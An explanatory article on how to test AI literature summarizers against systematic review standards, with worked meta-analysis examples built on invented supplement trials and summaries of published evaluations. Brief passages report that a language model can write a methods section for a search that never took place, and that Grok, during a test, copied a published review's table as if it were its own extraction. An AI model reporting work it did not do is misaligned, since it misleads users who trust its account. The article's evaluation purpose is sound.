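# Testing AI literature summarizers against systematic review standards

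## Systematic reviews, AI summarizers and the meaning of faithfulness

An AI summarizer is a tool that uses a language model to summarize or synthesize scientific literature. Some AI summarizers search for studies, while others work from papers the user supplies. Researchers, clinicians and the public now use them to learn what a group of papers shows collectively without reading the papers.

Medicine has an older and much slower way of summarizing research, the systematic review. Researchers answer a set question by a stated method for finding, selecting, appraising and combining all the relevant studies. Because the method is explicit, methodologists have worked out in detail how a review can go wrong, and a machine-written summary can go wrong in most of the same ways. This is the reason for holding AI summarizers to the standards of systematic reviews.

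The best-known publisher of such reviews is Cochrane, a non-profit network of researchers, practitioners and patient advocates that began in 1993. World Health Organization guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria rest on its reviews, according to *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook for review authors. In *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, Cochrane's chief executive, Soares-Weiser (2026), writes that people are shifting from search engines to chatbots for their health questions and that fewer now click through to full websites. Soares-Weiser adds that tens of thousands reach Cochrane's plain language summaries through AI-assisted platforms, many without ever opening the original. Cochrane has a stake in this, and tens of thousands is a small number beside the 40 million daily users who, by OpenAI's count, bring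 health care questions to ChatGPT. But readers who never open a review cannot notice errors in its summary.

### How a systematic review is made

Suppose someone wants to know whether a daily supplement prevents falls in older people. (The supplement and all the trials of it below are invented.) Review authors first restate the question as a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome (PICO). Here those might be people over 70 living at home, the supplement once a day, a placebo, and at least one fall within a year.

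Next, reviewers write a protocol, which fixes the methods before the work starts. Without one, reviewers who already know the studies may let that knowledge shape the question, the inclusion criteria or the choice of outcomes (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). Cochrane (2024) lists criteria fixed in advance among the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one.

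Systematic reviewers try to find every eligible study, in any language, published or not. Studies with disappointing results may never reach a journal (publication bias), so searching only journals can produce a skewed sample.

At the next stage, selection, Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies, with a procedure agreed beforehand for settling disagreements. This reduces both mistakes and the influence of one person's preferences. Reviewers must also treat several papers about one trial as a single study, and they must not exclude a study merely because its report gives the outcome in an unusable form. Both rules guard against errors that are easy to make and hard to detect afterwards. Counting a trial twice doubles its influence, and excluding trials with unusable outcome reports may remove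 the ones with disappointing results.

Two people also extract the data, including how many people took part, how many fell and how long the follow-up lasted. The reviewers then appraise each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design, conduct or reporting has distorted its result. For the supplement, they would ask how the trial assigned people to groups, whether the staff who counted falls knew who was taking the supplement, and how many participants dropped out.

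If the studies are alike enough, review authors combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) opens with a section headed "Do not start here!" because a pooled number can mislead badly when the earlier steps were careless. Finally, review authors draw a conclusion and state its certainty, which Cochrane's authors rate from high to very low under a scheme called GRADE. Cumpston and colleagues concede that the whole process often takes more than two years from the protocol's publication. Methodologists have turned its stages into checklists: PRISMA for reporting a review, and AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS for judging a finished one.

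### The numbers in a review

An effect size measures how much difference the intervention made. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, discourage Cochrane's authors from using the phrase because social scientists usually use it more narrowly, to mean the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome such as falling, a common measure is the risk ratio, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference.

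In invented trial A, 24 of 200 people on the supplement fell (12%), against 40 of 200 on placebo (20%). The risk ratio is 12/20, or 0.60, so the supplement group had a 40% lower risk. This ratio should be reported with the placebo group's 20% risk because, as Higgins and colleagues point out, a risk ratio of 0.75 could describe a drop from 80% to 60% or one from 4% to 3%. The risk ratio is also easily confused with the odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds of falling (the number who fell divided by the number who did not). For trial A the odds ratio is (24/176)/(40/160), or about 0.55, so misreading it as a risk ratio would turn a 40% reduction in risk into a 45% one. Higgins and colleagues call this mistake quite common in published studies and reviews, so an AI summarizer can copy it from a source as well as make it independently.

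Trial A had only 400 people, so a rerun would give a somewhat different answer. The 95% confidence interval shows the range of effects compatible with the trial's result, and it runs from 0.38 to 0.96, just short of 1. Trial B, with 1,000 people in each group, found 190 falls against 200, a risk ratio of 0.95 with an interval from 0.79 to 1.14.

To combine the two, the inverse-variance method takes a weighted average:

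$$\hat{Y}=\frac{\sum_i Y_i/SE_i^2}{\sum_i 1/SE_i^2}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the natural logarithm of trial *i*'s risk ratio and $SE_i$ is its standard error, a measure of the random error in the estimate. Large trials have small standard errors, so they get large weights. The formula uses logarithms because ratios don't average properly. A halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) should cancel out, but their plain average is 1.25, while their logarithms average to zero.

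| | Falls on supplement | Falls on placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 24 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96) | −0.511 | 0.238 | 17.6 (13%) |
| Trial B | 190 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.14) | −0.051 | 0.091 | 121.0 (87%) |
| Pooled | | | 0.90 (0.76 to 1.06) | −0.110 | 0.085 | 138.7 |

The pooled estimate is 0.90 with proper weights, rather than the 0.75 that equal weights would have given. The interval now includes 1, so the two trials together are compatible with a risk of falling that is a quarter lower or slightly higher.

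This is the fixed-effect version of the method, whose usual assumption is that both trials estimate the same underlying effect. A random-effects analysis lets the true effect differ from trial to trial. In its simplest form, the DerSimonian and Laird method, it gives 0.80 for these two trials, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.23. The data are the same and the headline number has moved a good deal, which is why Cochrane wants the choice of method in the protocol. (The arithmetic is at least easy to check from outside. Higgins and colleagues show how to recover a standard error from a published 95% interval: take the logarithm of both ends, subtract, and divide by 3.92.)

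Pooling reduces imprecision but not bias, because the formula above has no term for how well each trial was run. According to Cochrane, repeating an imprecise study many times would give scattered answers that are right on average, while repeating a biased study would still give the wrong answer on average.

### How an AI summarizer does the same job

An AI summarizer takes fewer steps than a systematic review and reaches its conclusion in minutes or less. It turns the question into search queries, retrieves documents, and reads them by putting their text, or sometimes just an abstract or excerpt, into the language model's input. It then writes an answer from that text and whatever the model retains from training, attaching references to sentences. Retrieval takes the place of the review's search and selection, reading takes the place of data extraction, and writing takes the place of everything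 from appraisal to the statement of certainty. These steps do not require the tool to assess risk of bias or calculate a pooled estimate, though a user can ask for both.

Chat assistants are the most familiar kind. They answer from what the model learned in training, often supplemented by a quick web search. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work similarly. Soares-Weiser acknowledges that the latest chatbots retrieve information from the internet, but objects that they don't do so systematically, so misinformation can displace trustworthy sources.

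Deep-research agents take longer. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes an agent that first plans by splitting the request into sub-questions, then explores the web for each one and generates a report. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) summarizes the common design as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. It lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit as commercial examples, and OpenScholar, which searches open-access papers, as an open-source one.

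Deep research resembles a systematic review more than a chat answer does, but it differs in how it decides what to look for. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formally describes an agent that chooses each action from its current research state, which includes the evidence gathered so far. What the agent has found therefore determines what it looks for next. This is sensible for exploring an unfamiliar subject, but a review protocol exists to limit this dependence, since an agent that finds three favorable trials early may search for more of the same. Human reviewers also change their plans, but a published protocol lets readers see that they did.

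Medical answer services are built for clinicians. The largest known example is OpenEvidence, which reports more than 200 million AI-powered health consultations (quoted in Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*). Finally, some tools work only from papers the user uploads. They do no searching, so the summary will leave out any paper the user didn't upload.

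### What "accurate" can mean

Someone asks an AI summarizer whether the supplement prevents falls. It retrieves the paper on trial A and answers that, in a randomized trial of 400 people over 70 living at home, 12% of those taking the supplement fell within a year, compared with 20% of those on placebo (risk ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.96). Is this answer accurate?

The summary matches the paper. Every number in it appears in the paper, it covers only the people and period that the trial studied, and it reports the uncertainty. Faithfulness in the strict sense is this agreement between a summary and its sources, including their scope and uncertainty.

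The answer does not match the whole body of evidence. Trial B is five times as large and found almost no effect, and the fixed-effect estimate from the two trials is 0.90, with an interval consistent with no effect. The answer contains no false sentence, but it fails because the tool didn't retrieve a paper, and nobody can discover that by checking the answer against its citation.

The evidence itself may also be unsound. Suppose that the staff who counted falls in trial A knew who was taking the supplement, and that the manufacturer ran a trial C, with 1,000 people and 200 falls in each group, but never published it. Adding trial C moves the fixed-effect estimate from 0.90 to 0.94. Leaving out trial A as too biased to use moves it to 0.98. A summary that reported both published trials perfectly would still have made the supplement look better than it is.

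Research on language models has mostly distinguished between content that is faithful to its source and content that is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) applied this distinction to one-sentence summaries of news articles and found invented or distorted material in more than 70% of them. When a model added something that a reader could not infer from the article, the addition was wrong over 90% of the time. The few remaining additions were unfaithful but true. Those models and percentages are long obsolete, but *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still sorts errors into those that contradict the source and those that contradict real-world facts, though it notes that competing schemes overlap. Its example of an error that contradicts the source is a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola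 vaccine when the article reports that the regulator approved it.

One can look up whether a regulator approved a vaccine, but to judge whether a supplement prevents falls one has only the studies, which may be biased or incomplete. Comparing a summary of scientific literature with "the world" therefore means asking both what all the evidence shows and how far to believe it.

A summary can also misreport a paper yet be closer to the truth than a faithful summary would be. For example, a tool asked to summarize trial A alone might write that the supplement makes little or no difference to falls. That summary would score well on a test of truth but fail a test of faithfulness, so a score means little until the tester has stated which comparison it rests on.

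Checking a summary against a document requires only the document, but checking it against the body of evidence requires someone to have assembled that evidence. This is why evaluators use published systematic reviews. Jung and colleagues, for example, define a statement's correctness by its agreement with a Cochrane review. Such a review also includes the reviewers' judgment of how sound the studies are, so agreement with it partly tests soundness too, but only within the limits of what the reviewers saw. If they never learned of trial C, a tool that repeats their conclusion will still get a full score.

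## Turning review standards into a scoring sheet

Comparing an AI summarizer's conclusion with a Cochrane review tests the conclusion but reveals little about how the summarizer reached it. A summarizer that was right about one question by luck may be wrong about the next. The checklists for systematic reviews can be used to judge the method as well. PRISMA 2020, AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS apply to reviews, and RoB 2 applies to the trials inside them. They measure different things, and it is easy to use one where another is needed.

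### What each standard judges

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that authors should report in a review, such as the full search strategy for every database and the reasons for excluding studies that looked eligible. Page and colleagues warn against using the list to assess how well authors conducted the review. For example, a review based on a terrible search can still satisfy the search item if it describes that search in full.

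AMSTAR 2 concerns conduct. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, wrote 16 questions for appraising reviews of health care interventions. The rater answers "yes", "no" or, for some items, "partial yes". If a review gives no information on an item, the answer is "no", because Shea and colleagues don't want raters to give authors the benefit of the doubt. They treat seven items as critical:

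- a protocol registered before the review began (item 2)
- an adequate literature search (item 4)
- a justification for each excluded study (item 7)
- an assessment of risk of bias in the included studies (item 9)
- appropriate methods of meta-analysis (item 11)
- an interpretation that takes risk of bias into account (item 13)
- an assessment of publication bias and its likely impact (item 15)

The overall rating depends on how many of these a review fails.

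| Overall confidence | Critical flaws | Non-critical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | None or one |
| Moderate | None | More than one |
| Low | One | Any number |
| Critically low | More than one | Any number |

Shea and colleagues strongly advise against adding the items up into a total score, which can hide a critical flaw. They let appraisers change the list of critical items in advance to suit the topic. Item 11 does not apply if a review has no meta-analysis, but they tell appraisers to watch for authors who single out individual studies in a narrative summary. That advice suits AI summarizers well, because a tool can write a fluent narrative without pooling any results.

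ROBIS (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) has a narrower target, the risk that the review process itself distorted the result. An assessor can begin by checking whether the review's question matches the one the reader needs answered. The assessor then examines four domains (eligibility criteria, finding and selecting studies, data collection and appraisal, and synthesis) and judges whether the review's authors allowed for any problems when they drew their conclusions. A review that includes only badly biased trials can still be at low risk of bias if its authors appraised the trials properly and concluded accordingly. Unlike AMSTAR 2, ROBIS lets the assessor answer "no information" and rate a domain "unclear" when the review leaves out necessary details.

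*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) works one level down, assessing a single result from a randomized trial. It covers five domains: the randomization process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Each domain has factual "signalling questions" and an algorithm that converts the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The assessor may override this rating. The overall rating is generally that of the worst domain, though several domains with "some concerns" can make it "high risk".

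Reviewers apply RoB 2 to one result at a time because bias can affect one outcome in a trial but not another. In the invented trial A, staff who knew who was taking the supplement could easily have miscounted falls, but could hardly have miscounted deaths. An evaluator can use RoB 2 to check the appraisals an AI summarizer produces, but not to grade the summarizer itself, because it is not a trial.

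### What an evaluator can observe

A published review has a methods section, while an AI output may be four sentences long. Much of what the standards cover leaves a trace only in the tool's logs, meaning the stored queries, retrieved documents and intermediate steps of a run. A scoring sheet for AI outputs could therefore look like this:

| What to look for | AMSTAR 2 items | PRISMA items | ROBIS | Where to look | Does it apply to a short answer? |
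|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question (PICO) | 1 | 4, 5 | Domain 1 | Output and the user's request | Yes |
| Protocol | 2 (critical) | 24 | Domain 1 | Logs: a plan dated before the first search | No |
| Search record | 4 (critical) | 6, 7 | Domain 2 | Logs: queries, sources, dates | No |
| Second check of selection and extraction | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | Domains 2, 3 | Logs | No |
| Excluded studies, with reasons | 7 (critical) | 16b | Domain 2 | Output; logs for documents retrieved but not used | No |
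| Description of included studies | 8, 10 | 17 | Domain 3 | Output | In part |
| Appraisal of included studies | 9 (critical) | 11, 18 | Domain 3 | Output; logs for the method | In part |
| Method of synthesis | 11 (critical), 12, 14 | 13, 20 | Domain 4 | Output; logs for calculations | Only if it combines results |
| Missing evidence | 15 (critical) | 14, 21 | Domain 4 | Output | Only as a caution |
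| Limits, and a conclusion that allows for them | 13 (critical) | 23 | Phase 3 | Output | Yes |
| Funding and competing interests | 16 | 25, 26 | Not covered | The tool maker's disclosures | Once per tool |

PRISMA items 15 and 22, on certainty, are missing from the table because GRADE deals with certainty in far more detail.

Shea and colleagues removed the "not applicable" answer from AMSTAR 2 because they considered every item relevant to a modern systematic review. A chatbot's reply is not a systematic review, so scoring it on the full list would rate practically every short answer as critically low and would not help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. PRISMA's 12-item checklist for abstracts is a better fit because a paragraph or two can satisfy its requirements, which include reporting the sources searched, the included studies and the limitations.

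Full marks would be an unfair target for an AI report, because published human reviews often miss many items themselves. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) assembled 108 published systematic reviews from emergency medicine and rehabilitation that human raters had already scored. The median abstract contained 5 of 12 items, and the median main text contained 28 of 41. An evaluator should score some human reviews on the same sheet before concluding that an AI report is poorly documented.

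The logs matter because a language model can write a methods section for a search that never took place, and readers can't detect this from the text alone. The protocol is also hard to verify. A deep-research agent's initial plan is the nearest equivalent, but the agent changes its plan as it reads. Whiting and colleagues point out that judging whether authors set their criteria in advance usually requires a document that predates the review. For an agent, this means comparing a time-stamped plan with what the agent then did.

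### An accurate report with the lowest rating

Suppose a deep-research tool reports on whether the supplement reduces falls. It finds trials A and B, pools them to a risk ratio of 0.90 (0.76 to 1.06) and concludes that the supplement may reduce falls modestly or not at all. Every statement matches its source, but the tool supplies no protocol, list of excluded studies or appraisal of the two trials.

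Under AMSTAR 2, the report fails items 2, 7 and 9. It also fails item 13, because it never assessed the risk of bias and so can't allow for it. These are four critical flaws, and two are enough for a rating of critically low, even if the search, the statistics and the treatment of publication bias were perfect. That rating means nobody should rely on the report for an accurate and comprehensive summary of the studies.

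All the report's statements are nevertheless correct. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that AMSTAR 2 detects flaws with "uncertain impact on findings", such as the missing list of exclusions. The summarizer may have rejected only irrelevant papers, in which case the omission did no harm, or it may have discarded a third published trial that found no benefit. Readers can't tell which happened, which is a good reason for low confidence but isn't evidence of a false statement.

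Shea and colleagues also allow that a critical flaw may not be fatal if further information, for instance from the review's authors, shows that the original answer was wrong. An AI tool's logs can provide such information. A dated plan and a record of rejected documents, with reasons, might show that the tool met items 2 and 7. The missing appraisal would still account for two critical flaws, so the rating would not change. It shouldn't change in this case, because trial A is the biased one, and without it only trial B's 0.95 remains.

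A second tool might supply a registered protocol, complete search strings, a table of exclusions and a careful RoB 2 assessment of each trial, but swap the columns when extracting trial A, recording 40 falls on the supplement and 24 on placebo. Trial A's risk ratio then becomes 1.67 and the pooled estimate 1.02 (0.86 to 1.21). The logs show two separate extraction passes that made the same mistake, so even item 6, on extracting data in duplicate, gets a "yes", and the report can be rated high although its pooled estimate is wrong.

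A human review team careful enough to register a protocol is probably also careful with its numbers, so good method is reasonable evidence of good content. It is weaker evidence for an AI tool, which can generate a protocol and a table of exclusions with almost no effort. A scoring sheet therefore needs a separate column for whether the statements match their sources.

### Can AI do the scoring?

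Two of AMSTAR 2's developers needed 15 to 32 minutes to rate each review, not counting the time to read it. Anyone testing several tools on hundreds of questions will want a model to do the rating. Three studies from 2025 tested models as scorers, but only on papers written by people.

In the largest test by Kataoka and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max checked 120 rehabilitation reviews against PRISMA. Its sensitivity was 95.1%, so it passed nearly all the items that human raters had marked as reported. Its specificity was 49.3%, so it also passed about half of the missing items. For 14 items, it detected none of the omissions. For example, the human raters found that 68 reviews had not properly listed and defined the outcomes they sought, and the model passed all 68.

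Its overall accuracy of 78.2% is less impressive than it sounds. The published figures imply that the reviews reported about 63% of the items, so a scorer that marked every item as reported would have been right about 63% of the time.

Such a scorer would also understate the differences between tools. Kataoka and colleagues' sheet has 53 items. If the same error rates held for AI-written reports, which they did not test, a report containing 33 of the items would score about 42, and one containing 10 would score about 31. The 23-item gap would shrink to about 10 because the worse report would gain more.

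The balance differed in other models. In a smaller test on ten reviews, GPT-5 recognized 77.2% of the reported items and 85.7% of the missing ones, while the older GPT-4o recognized 97.3% of the reported items but only 33.9% of the missing ones. Supplying the checklist affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Without it, average accuracy across ten models fell from about 79% to 45%.

CONSORT is the counterpart of PRISMA for reports of randomized trials. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 models on 150 trial reports. Two methodologists had labeled each of 37 items in every report as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and a third settled their disagreements. The best model's chance-corrected agreement with these labels was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than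 chance.

The models recognized compliant items well, but their best F1 score on non-compliant items was 0.385. F1 combines the share of non-compliant items that a model finds with the share of its flags that are right, and its maximum is 1. The models often mistook an omission for an item that did not apply. A typical justification was that the article mentioned no changes to the trial's methods, but CONSORT treats that omission as a failure to report. The models also accepted a description of how a trial generated its random sequence as proof that it had concealed upcoming assignments, which is a separate safeguard. The prompt may have worsened the results because it told the models to list only items that were non-compliant or not applicable, so any item a model overlooked counted as compliant.

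Judging a trial's risk of bias takes more than checking whether its report contains a particular sentence. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, apply RoB 2 to 40 trials from Cochrane reviews. The model assessed bias in the effect of being assigned to a treatment for 20 trials, and in the effect of adhering to it for the other 20. Its overall judgments matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time in the assignment group and 70% in the adherence group.

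Both figures are worse than they look. Cochrane rated all 20 adherence trials as high risk, so a rater that always answered "high" would have scored 100%. Cochrane rated 12 of the 20 assignment trials as "some concerns", so always answering "some concerns" would have scored 60%, slightly better than the model. Three experienced reviewers, working by consensus, matched Cochrane on 85% and 100%.

The model agreed with the three reviewers on the individual signalling questions an average of 83.2% of the time. When Huang and colleagues fed its answers into RoB 2's algorithm instead of letting it make the final judgment, agreement with Cochrane rose from 70% to 90% on the adherence trials, but improved much less on the assignment trials. AMSTAR 2's rule for overall confidence is just as mechanical, so an evaluator could use a model to answer the 16 questions and ordinary code to calculate the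 rating.

Huang and colleagues also ran every assessment twice. The two runs agreed 85.2% of the time on average, but the model's judgments on individual domains matched Cochrane's only about 65% of the time. Repeating a run is a poor substitute for the second reviewer that AMSTAR 2 calls for, because a model can repeat its mistakes.

He et al. suggest that models could clear the obviously well-reported items and leave the harder ones to experts, but the PRISMA results are evidence against this. By the published rates, about 24% of the items that Qwen3-Max passed were actually missing, while about 15% of its "missing" flags were wrong. The passes therefore need more checking than the flags, and they made up nearly four-fifths of its answers, so the model would save less labor than its speed suggests.

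People also have trouble with missing information. Two reviewers who tested ROBIS on eight reviews agreed on 26 of 40 ratings, and Whiting and colleagues traced some of the disagreements to how each reviewer handled details missing from the reviews. Newer models may well be better scorers than those of 2024 and 2025. Before trusting one, an evaluator should have two people rate a sample of the AI outputs being tested, then measure how many real omissions the model catches.

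### AI-written reviews against a human one

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues used PRISMA to judge whole reviews drafted by AI. *Scientific Reports* published the study in November 2025, but the researchers ran the tests in February and April of that year. They compared output from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Grok with their own group's recent review of a radioactive treatment for metastatic prostate cancer. They kept the prompts simple to imitate users without special training.

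The best tool found 13 of the review's 18 studies. For the writing task, the researchers supplied all 18 papers and the human-made tables and figures, so the drafts did not depend on each tool's own search. Five raters graded every section by majority vote, and the title was the only section they found fully appropriate in any draft. Only Claude produced a reference list. The shortest draft had 487 words, compared with 4,252 in the human paper. In a side test, a customized ChatGPT rated the 18 studies for risk of bias with ROBINS-E, a tool for observational studies. Its chance-corrected agreement with the human ratings was 0.29.

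These drafts do sound poor, but we can't tell from the grading how many of their statements were wrong. To count as appropriate, a section had to agree at least 70% with the human paper, so a draft that was right where the human review was wrong, or that arranged the evidence differently, would have lost marks. A single grade also covered both missing and incorrect content, which the worked example separates. The raters were also study authors, grading competitors to a paper from their own group. The title is broad for a comparison on one topic with unoptimized prompts, although the researchers limit their conclusion to use without prompt engineering.

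Grok's part in the data-extraction task had to be abandoned because the tool found the human review online and presented the review's table. The same problem could affect any test that uses a published review as the answer key.

### What the review organizations require

Organizations that publish systematic reviews have mostly addressed reviews that people write using AI for part of the work. Their main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas and Hair, members of the group behind RAISE, describe its history in their slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The first version, a single paper, appeared in September 2024. The second, from the summer of 2025, consists of three papers: recommendations for each role, guidance on building and evaluating tools, and guidance on choosing and using them. The group has since updated the second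 version twice and submitted it to a journal. The program for the US National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) lists a talk by Thomas and Hair on April 23, as part of the academies' work on new standards for systematic reviews.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, all of which support the aims of RAISE. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigor or integrity. They remain responsible for the result and must keep human oversight. They must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, including those about eligibility, risk of bias and certainty. The declaration should cover the tool's name, version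 and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it works for the task, its limitations, and any interest the authors have in the tool. Help with spelling and grammar generally needs no declaration.

The four organizations ask tool makers for public information on how the tool works and on its terms of use, public and fully reported evaluations, and a public account of its strengths, limitations and biases. They can only request this, since they don't regulate the makers, but they do have some leverage over authors. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, slides based on the third RAISE paper, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise reviewers to consider rejecting a tool if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, if the performance claims rest only on the developer's own tests, or if users can't audit its outputs.

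PRISMA 2020 already calls for details of automation tools used in selecting studies, collecting data and assessing risk of bias (items 8, 9 and 11). *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (2026) describes a newer framework, PRISMA-trAIce, for reporting AI as a method in evidence synthesis. AMSTAR 2 has no item on automation, so a rater must decide whether an AI can count as one of the two reviewers in items 5 and 6. Flemyng and colleagues see some promise in that arrangement for rapid reviews, where often only one person screens the abstracts, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

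RAISE assigns duties to review authors, methodologists, publishers and developers. A patient who asks a chatbot about a supplement is none of these, and no review author checks the answer before the patient reads it. RAISE also sets no pass mark, even for the professionals. Thomas and Hair ask "What's good enough?" on a slide and note that the field has no consensus.

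## Testing whether the tool found, selected and extracted the right studies

Evaluators have to decide what to measure before they can decide what score is good enough. This is fairly easy for the first stages of a review, because a published systematic review lists the studies it included and often the numbers taken from each. Evaluators can compare the tool's list and numbers with these.

### Recall, precision, sensitivity and specificity

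Recall is the share of the eligible studies that a tool found, and precision is the share of what it found that was eligible. If 20 eligible trials of the supplement exist and the tool returns 30 trials, 15 of them eligible, its recall is 75% and its precision is 50%.

In screening, the tool keeps some records from a fixed list and rejects the rest. People who test screening usually call recall "sensitivity". They also report specificity, the share of ineligible records that the tool rejected. They can't calculate specificity for an open web search, because nobody can count the ineligible papers it passed over.

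Suppose a database search returns 10,000 records, 50 of them eligible, and an AI screener keeps 48 of the eligible records and 209 of the ineligible ones. Its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity is 97.9%, but its precision is only 19% (48 of 257), because even a small error rate produces many false positives among 9,950 ineligible records. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because this screener scores 97.9% while one that rejected all 10,000 records would score 99.5%.

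*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced sample of 800 records, the best precision was 0.927. On the full search results of 119,695 records, the best combinations of model and prompt had a sensitivity between 0.756 and 1.000, but their precision was between 0.004 and 0.096. At a precision of 0.004, reviewers would have to check an average of 250 selected records to find one that belongs in the review.

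Wrongly including a study is tedious but harmless, while wrongly rejecting one is worse because people rarely look through the rejects again. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity, the share of relevant studies the tool kept, as a separate figure. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for screening and extraction, acknowledges that its screening scores don't isolate sensitivity because they average performance on included and excluded records.

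The number of missed studies is also worth reporting. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash screened titles and abstracts for five reviews with a recall of at least 90%, and cut the human workload by 62% to 97%. The smallest of those reviews had 20 eligible studies, so 90% recall there would mean missing two, and whether this matters would depend on which two were missed.

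### Recall by study weight

Recall counts every study equally, but a meta-analysis does not. Imagine a different body of evidence on the supplement, with one large trial and five small ones. In the large trial, 400 of 2,000 people fell in each group. In each small trial, 12 of 100 people fell on the supplement and 20 of 100 on placebo. The fixed-effect method from the first section gives these results:

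| Trials the tool found | Recall | Share of total weight | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 100% | 100% | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) |
| The five small trials | 83% | 15% | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.81) |
| The large trial only | 17% | 85% | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |

A tool with 83% recall would report that the supplement prevents two falls in five. A tool with 17% recall would come much closer to the full result. An evaluator can detect this by adding up the weights of the studies that the tool found:

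$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{found}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of study *i* in the reference review's meta-analysis. The evaluator should use the same meta-analysis method as the review, because the weights depend on it. A random-effects analysis of the same six trials, using the DerSimonian and Laird method, gives the large trial 35% of the weight instead of 85%. If the review did not pool results, each study's number of participants is a rough substitute.

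Weighted recall should accompany ordinary recall rather than replace it, because a small trial may be the only one that recorded a particular harm, and a large trial may be badly biased. The headline figures in the evaluations below all count studies equally, so they can't show how much the missed studies would have changed a result.

### How much AI searches find

*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (2026), a slide presentation by Gaelen Adam of Brown University to the US National Academies, summarizes a review of 18 studies of 22 AI search tools. Compared with searches designed by people, the tools had a median recall of 17% and a median precision of 7%. The reviewers last searched the literature in October 2025, and a team is updating the review under contract to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

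Recall ran from 0% to 97% and precision from 0% to 94%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool. The review also covers machine learning in general, and its cutoff excludes studies of the 2026 models. For comparison, Adam reports a median recall of 98% in seven studies of tools that classify a paper's study design, but those tools are given the paper and don't have to find it.

Some developers claim much better results. Elicit, which sells a tool for systematic reviews, advertises its own figures of 95% recall for its search and 97% sensitivity for its abstract screening.

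Adam points out that a search can only be evaluated retrospectively, against studies already known to belong in the review. If the list of known studies is incomplete, a relevant study missing from it may not count toward the tool's score when the tool finds it.

### A test on 102 weather articles

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI tools from search to finished synthesis. Schultz had led a 2025 review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. That review found 102 peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase, of which 18 discussed the plume substantially and 84 only mentioned it in passing.

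In late July and early August 2026, the researchers used the same prompt to ask five tools for as many articles containing the phrase as possible. They ran two of them, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, in a browser with cleared cookies, then repeated the search after Al Kalbani had logged in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

| Tool | Model | Articles found | After library login |
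|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web interface) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Excluding the login runs, the five tools together found 57 of the 102 articles. Each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial ones. Gemini's count may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16, and the researchers credited only named articles.

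The results before login are a misleading measure of how well Codex and Claude Code search. Codex's result was nearly three times Claude Code's before login, but the two were almost level afterwards. Claude Code gained 64 articles from logging in, more than the 35-article gap between the best and worst of the five tools in the first comparison.

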